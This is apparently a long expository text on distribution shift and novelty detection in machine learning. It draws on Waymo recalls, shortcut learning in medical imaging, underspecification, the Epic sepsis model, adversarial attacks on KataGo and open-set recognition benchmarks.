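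So the system could represent the bus, its signals and the duty to wait, but it put the wrong one of two aims first. One could call this a qualification problem, since the rule "get out of a priority vehicle's way" needs the exception "unless it is a school bus letting children on or off". But the software already had everything it needed to apply that exception, whereas our parcel robot could not even represent a lock. The failure also didn't come from anything new in the world, since it began after a change in the cars' own software. Waymo fixed the software so that the cars no longer put the wrong aim first, and it had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025.

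*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after the update. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them, but a priority rule that Waymo had already corrected is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

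One of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crash injuries. The software had the right category but was uncertain whether it applied, so it referred the question to a person. As in Tempe, safety then depended on a human who got it wrong, though this one was answering a specific question rather than watching a road for hours.

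Waymo's cars also seem better prepared than Uber's for people in unexpected places. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Blad that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash too, and is examining whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at that time of day.

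Failures at dark traffic signals are harder to classify. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) mention that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, and attribute this to confusion about the lack of traffic lights. That could describe either a car with no rule for dark signals or one that has a rule but is not confident enough to apply it. A designer would add a rule to the first car, but would change when the second applies its existing rule.

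Another Waymo recall, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross, and slow down without stopping. The car could represent the flood but responded badly to it. An earlier Waymo recall followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* gives no cause for those collisions, so the cars could have failed to detect the barriers, classify them or react in time.

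Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones is the closest match to the locked door. Its cars could enter a closed section of freeway and continue at speed, and NHTSA describes the planned remedy as software that detects when a car is in a construction zone and avoids entering one. This suggests that the cars could not reliably detect that a road on their map was closed, much as the parcel robot could not distinguish a locked door from an open one. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. For the floods, NHTSA reports that the interim remedy was similar, with stricter weather limits and updated maps. These measures did not enable the cars to recognize floodwater or roadworks, but they could be in place long before new software was ready.

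## Why do trained systems fail on data unlike their training data?

A classifier can fail to apply the correct label, even when that label is one of its options, because the examples it learned from differ from the data it later classifies. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Testing the classifier on examples held out from the training data does not reveal the shift.

### What can change

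A classifier may receive an input from a class that its designers left out. Holder and colleagues give as examples a new disease in medical images and a new species in wildlife photographs. The classifier assigns each to one of the classes it was trained on, as the insect classifier does with a leaf, so its answer is wrong whichever class it picks.

The classes can also stay the same while the inputs look different. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives the example of lane markings partly covered by snow. "Lane marking" is still the correct label, so a better classifier could get it right. A human driver usually recognizes the marking by working out where the rest of the line must be.

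The relation between input and label can change even if the inputs look the same. Suppose a cloudy patch appears on 80% of chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and on 10% of the others. In a hospital where 34% of the X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, a patch means pneumonia about 80% of the time. In a clinic where only 1% do, it means pneumonia about 7% of the time. A program trained at the hospital would diagnose pneumonia far too often at the clinic, even though each X-ray would resemble those it was trained on.

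If x is the input and y is its label, snow changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). Moving from the hospital to the clinic changes p(y | x), so a program that checks only for unusual inputs could miss the change.

### Shortcuts

Classifiers do so badly on changed inputs partly because they often learn something other than what their designers intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. To demonstrate one, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement,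 but when the researchers moved the stars and moons, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

A classifier could fit those training pictures with at least three rules, based on the shape, the location, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. Held-out pictures can't show which rule a network has learned, since all three give the same answers on them. A test with shapes of random sizes would expose a network that counts pixels. Designers can also rule out a shortcut by choosing a different network. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used location in this way.

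Photographs contain many similar cues. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it may then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and standard networks that classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in colour despite their poor colour vision.

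### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut of this kind in networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

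They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
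| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on pooled test data, but no more than 0.805 on either source separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital.

About 91% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one of each at random, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH in 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of cases. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all these pairs right. In another 25% of cases, both X-rays come from the same source and the rule is right half the time by chance, which adds about 12.5%. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues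 measured an AUROC of 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the image completely.

The network's Indiana score of 0.815 was slightly higher than its score on either of its training sources alone, so the drop from the pooled score of 0.931 does not mean that it was worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. The pooled score was misleadingly high, and anyone who relied on it would have expected too much from the network at a new hospital.

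A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

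To test whether networks use such clues, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on pooled test data | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
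| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was unrelated to the hospital, the network did equally well at home and in Indiana. The more closely the two were related, the higher the score at home and the wider the gap. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there had pneumonia, so the small differences within that column may be due to chance. But the gaps between the last two columns are large in all four unbalanced cases, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

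A network can learn a shortcut that works in every hospital but is useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that learned to detect the tube could score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19

During the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many took these from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a network could use it as a shortcut instead of learning signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published systems. Their COVID-19 images came from a collection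 of 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their other images came from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

To find the cause, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced the predictions. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without the disease and divided them by about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

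The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers. They concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

They also warned that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a network that recognises the patient's sex will do better than chance at both. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used the published systems on patients, partly because laboratory tests were available. The false results therefore probably did little direct harm.

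Choosing data from similar sources does not necessarily solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second group of networks only on X-rays from one Spanish region, and these also did much worse on outside data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that check a collection for specific shortcuts. Tests with these programs showed that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

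A classifier can perform worse on new data even when the data come from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on its original data set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The two sets began within a month of each other, but the second continued for almost a year longer. Patients, treatments or the virus may have changed in those extra months, but the two scores alone do not show what caused the drop.

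### Underspecification

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut raised the network's score on held-out data, so the usual test favoured it. In other cases, the test can't separate the models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

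The stars and moons make a simple example. Let s be 1 for a star's shape and −1 for a moon's, and let c be 1 for a location where stars appeared in training and −1 for a location where moons did. A classifier computes

score = w₁s + w₂c

and answers "star" if the score is positive. In the training data, s and c are always equal, so only the sum of the weights matters. If we now put every shape in the wrong kind of place, c becomes −s.

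| w₁ | w₂ | Score in training | Score with locations reversed | Result after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2s | 2s | Always right |
| 1 | 1 | 2s | 0 | Cannot decide |
| 0 | 2 | 2s | −2s | Always wrong |

All three classifiers have the same loss on the training data and on any held-out data from the same source, so no amount of such data would help a designer choose between them.

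D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from about 300 million other images. They then tested all the copies on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

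| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On ordinary pictures, the copies were almost equally accurate. On pixelated ones, the differences in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 were more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly helped to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes.

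The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could therefore get a better or worse system depending on a random number, and the standard test would not show which one it had.

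Underspecification explains why identical training can produce different failures, but it accounts for only a small part of the failures in the table. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by two or three. Every copy did badly, so picking the best of 50 would help only a little. A designer who wants to classify pixelated pictures needs different training data or a different network.

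### Have larger pretrained models narrowed the gap?

BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test in the table, and its lead was much larger on the difficult ones. It led by 10 points on ordinary ImageNet, 26 on ObjectNet and more than 40 on blurred pictures. BiT was both larger and pretrained, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed. It still lost at least about a third of its accuracy on most of the distorted pictures, and its copies varied in accuracy even more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

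Newer results also show a substantial gap. The pretrained networks in the Finnish lake study did much worse on the next year's specimens, although that test was harder in other ways. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning is not limited to certain kinds of network and that adding data does not necessarily help. More X-rays from the same two hospitals, for example, would only make the link between hospital and diagnosis clearer.

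A larger training set helps most when it is also more varied. A network trained on millions of blurred photographs will handle blur better, but for that network blur is no longer a shift from the training data. Cummings doubted how far designers could get by collecting examples of every new condition, since each new sensor needs its own data in each kind of weather. Pretraining has weakened this objection for everyday photographs, because the internet supplies so many of them. The objection is stronger for a hospital's scanners and patients, for which designers usually have much less data.

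### A sepsis alarm that did worse than expected

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a program in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the program on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

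*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

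The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects the different definitions of sepsis used to label cases, as well as any difference between Michigan's patients and Epic's. A Michigan researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, University of Michigan). The same patient could therefore count as a sepsis case under one definition but not the other.

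The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the orders predict well, but an alert that depends on them may come after the doctor has already acted. The chest tube would mislead a lung classifier in much the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, so it did worse than guessing in at least one test and quite well in another.

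Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, but the second trains on each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

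| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But a threshold chosen at one site can work poorly at another. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. All four health systems had already trained the program on their own records, so the study does not show how well it works without local data.

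### Is the model failing, or the workflow?

A medical AI system can fail because the model's scores don't separate sick patients from healthy ones, or because staff can't make good use of even accurate scores. It can be hard to tell which from the results alone.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four out of five patients flagged there did not have sepsis, mostly because sepsis was rare. Of every 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 had sepsis, and the program caught 11 of them. It wrongly flagged only 4% of the rest, but that came to 39 people. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff at the four sites would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

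Other failures depend on how a hospital organises its work. The second version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before this point. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. A hospital could give the program a chance to help more of them by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, which would depend on both the model and the staff.

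Google met similar difficulties with a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system had done about as well as specialists on stored photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and her colleagues studied its use in eleven Thai clinics. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and, before the system was introduced, often waited weeks for a specialist to read the pictures.

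In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, because they were not clear enough to grade. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. The clinics had to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

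None of those rejections was a wrong diagnosis. The photographs had changed while the correct labels stayed the same, and the designers had sensibly made the system refuse pictures it might misclassify. But they had not prepared for how often this would happen in an ordinary clinic or how much it would burden patients. Better lighting, a second attempt at the photograph or a less strict quality rule might have helped. A less strict rule is risky, though, because a network may accept an unfamiliar kind of photograph and give unreliable results, as the experiment with the fifth camera shows.

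Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested the system in Thailand's national screening programme and reported in 2022 that it detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists reading the same photographs. The model could therefore work well on Thai patients when the photographs were good enough.

### How can a superhuman Go program lose?

The rules of Go are short and complete, and they determine the result of every finished game. Go also has no unfamiliar cameras or disputed diagnoses. If a closed description of the task were enough to make a trained system reliable, Go programs should be reliable.

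KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe training another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it to form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well in general. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The method was simple enough for Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, to learn it and beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

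The ring broke no rules and added nothing new to the game. Positions with such rings are probably rare when KataGo plays itself, so its training gave it little practice in judging them. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and any training run covers only a tiny fraction. A program with unlimited time could work out the right move from the rules alone, but KataGo searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches, much as a planner uses a heuristic. A planner's designers can sometimes prove that its heuristic never overestimates, but nobody has a comparable proof for KataGo's network.

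KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with training the program repeatedly against new attackers and replacing its convolutional network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. Holder and colleagues, who count these attacks among the novelties of open worlds, point out that falling performance helps a program detect such an attack. Countering it is harder, because the program has to adapt quickly with very little experience of the new strategy.

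## Can a system tell that it has left its task space?

KataGo loses games when an opponent finds a new kind of attack, so its developers can see that something is wrong. An insect classifier rarely gets such feedback because nobody checks most of its answers. Any warning that a specimen belongs to none of its 54 taxa therefore has to come from the picture itself.

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs that belong to a known class and rejecting those that do not. According to *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022), Walter Scheirer and his colleagues formalised it in 2013. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) summarises the definition as balancing errors among the known classes against the risk of accepting unknown inputs. A classifier could avoid that risk by rejecting every input, but it would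 then be useless.

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which requires no novel examples.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, since a classifier might be less confident about something new. Another is the highest logit. The earlier example of a stonefly and a leaf shows how the two differ:

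| Picture | Logits | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonefly | 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Leaf | −8.0, −9.5, −9.9 | 0.73 | −8.0 |

You can tell these two pictures apart by their highest logit, but not by their highest softmax probability. The numbers are invented, and a real leaf might well get a higher logit than this.

Both scores can be badly wrong on very strange inputs. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so doubling every feature would double every logit. The stonefly's logits would become 4.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and its highest probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.93, even if no training image had features nearly that strong. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on softmax probabilities helps somewhat but does not satisfy Scheirer's formal definition.

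A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training examples, usually by comparing features instead of pixels. The detector can use the distance to the nearest example or the average distance to the nearest few. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the local outlier factor method divides the input's distance from its neighbours by their distance from their own neighbours. If an input is 3 units from its neighbours and they are 1 unit from theirs, the result is about 3, which is suspicious. If the neighbours are also 3 units from theirs, the result is about 1.

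An isolation forest finds outliers without calculating distances. It repeatedly splits the training data at random until each example is alone. An input that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier.

The fourth score is reconstruction error. Dietterich traces it to NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s, whose network predicted the steering angle from a camera image and also had to reproduce the image. A poor reproduction suggested that the road looked unlike the training images and that the steering angle was unreliable. Newer versions use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If the list is too long, the network learns to compress images in general and reproduces novel ones just as well. Dietterich says very few people can get the method to work.

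### How well did these scores work?

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022), Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich compared several scores for detecting novel images. They trained a network on 80 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, then tested it on equal numbers of images from those 80 and from the other 20. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a simpler collection, using six known categories and four new ones. The table gives the average AUROC, here the chance that a random novel image is scored as more novel than a random familiar one.

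| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| *Detector trained on the new categories* | *0.79* | *0.91* |
| *Detector and network both trained on them* | *0.81* | *0.99* |

On CIFAR-100, the two outlier methods did no better than guessing. The local outlier factor did worse than guessing, because it usually rated a familiar image as more unusual than a new one. Dietterich's maps of such features suggest why. Training pulls images of the known classes away from the centre into separate clusters, while most images of new classes stay near the centre. Outlier methods look for isolated points at the edge, but in these maps most points at the edge are images of known classes.

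The rows in italics rely on labelled examples of the supposedly unknown categories, so they are not usable methods. Garrepalli and colleagues included them to find out whether the errors came from the scores or the features. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained on the new categories reached only 0.79 with the same features, so a better score could have gained about 0.07. Training the network itself on all 100 categories added very little. On CIFAR-10, better features made more difference. These figures are estimates of the best possible result, since another type of detector might do better with the same features.

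### Does a more accurate classifier detect novelty better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are usually better at detecting new ones. On small standard tests, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting new ones was 0.95. On ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes that resembled known ones and 0.63 for new classes that were easier to detect. They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied alterations of the images, and used its highest logit to score how likely an image was to belong to a known class. This beat the best specialised methods on four of six standard tests.

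More accurate classifiers may be better at detecting inputs outside their task because they also tend to give more reliable probabilities, which makes low confidence a better warning sign. This is good news for designers, who want higher accuracy anyway.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a limit to the effect. They tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and no detector was best for every version. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training method, and then declined slightly. Some newer training methods, such as blending two training images into one, make the scores of familiar and novel images overlap more. The correlation for the decline was only −0.08, so it is safer to conclude that extra accuracy stops helping than that it does harm.

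Krumpl and colleagues also showed that the highest softmax probability only partly distinguishes new images from difficult ones. The average AUROC for separating novel images from familiar ones was 0.91 when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 0.68 when it had misclassified them.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and his colleague Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the highest logit helps detect new objects. A network learns features that respond to parts of the known objects. A new object has fewer of these parts, so it activates fewer features, and its highest logit is lower. Under this hypothesis, an elephant gets a low score from a network that has never seen one because its head does not activate the features for other animals' heads. The trunk and tusks contribute little because the network has no features for them.

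To test this, the two researchers trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats and buses, to use as new objects. In each photograph of a familiar object, they blurred the object but left the background sharp. If blurring weakened a feature, that feature must have depended at least partly on the object. They then calculated how much each feature lowered the highest logit for photographs of the new objects.

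In the photograph with the lowest score, the highest logit was 7.5 below its usual level for that class. Features that normally respond to the known object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in the networks tested, and Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

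A detector that works this way has predictable blind spots. A network trained to recognize elephants still produces a high "elephant" logit for an elephant with wings, because all the usual elephant features are present and the wings don't lower the score. A photograph of a familiar object next to a new one can also pass, because the familiar object activates enough features by itself.

A system can make the opposite error, mistaking a familiar object for a new one, when something hides part of it. When the researchers compared novel objects with blurred familiar ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. In a stream sample, the system might therefore flag a stonefly that had lost its legs as new and accept a leaf with a stonefly on it as familiar.

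New classes that closely resemble known ones are especially hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake such classes for known ones. A classifier could miss an invasive insect this way if the insect looks like a native species.

### Do the usual methods answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of score. Designers want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but distance methods instead measure whether its features are unusual, and logit methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

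In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely, and a distance method got an AUROC of 0.54. Logit methods had trouble with familiar photographs that contained several objects, because a classifier can be unsure which object to name. They separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

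Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, such as adding a "something else" label and training the network on examples of it. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters, which are more like porcupines.

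Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions for a large collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. A designer who wants a car to recognise pedestrians in snow might not accept that loss. Combining several networks and measuring their uncertainty has a different drawback. As the networks get more data of the familiar kind, uncertainty about their parameters falls, but that decrease does not indicate whether a new input is familiar.

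Larger models trained on more varied data learn more useful features, and Li and colleagues recommend such training. But they found that even the largest version of DINOv2 could not separate all the novel images from familiar ones in a difficult test. A detector trained on this model's features, with examples of both kinds, still had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Tests can also make detectors look better than they are. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that learn from examples of novel images. Researchers usually test these detectors on other images from the same collection. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 0.945 in this test but only 0.747 when the novel images came from a collection it had not seen. A simple distance-based method that used no novel examples scored 0.808. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the collection, much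 as the pneumonia networks learned to recognise the hospital. On ImageNet, the same type of detector fell from 0.989 to 0.917, still above the simple method's 0.891.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that estimate requires an assumption about the other distribution. In one example, familiar values cluster around 0 and novel values around 2, both with a spread of 1. A detector that uses only an accurate model of the familiar values will flag anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Someone who knows that novel values tend to be higher can flag only high values and get 0.92.

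*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Li and colleagues are right that current scores measure something other than novelty, but no replacement could detect every kind of novelty, so a designer has to decide which kinds to prepare for.

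In some narrow tasks, a system can detect inputs from outside its task space fairly easily. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) tests two systems that recognise individual cows by their muzzles and reject cows they do not know. They reached AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.996. Unknown cows differ from known cows in much the same way as known cows differ from one another, so the features that identify cows probably also help to reject unknown ones. This does not apply to a leaf in an insect net, because a leaf does not differ from insects in the way that insects differ from one another.

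Systems still do poorly on the hardest current tests of whether they can detect novel images. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's own test images for mistakes and found 655 that showed something outside its 1,000 categories. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. The researchers combined eight modern classifiers with 21 detectors and set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. The best combination accepted 64% of the novel images. They also tried models such as CLIP, but every combination accepted at least 51%.

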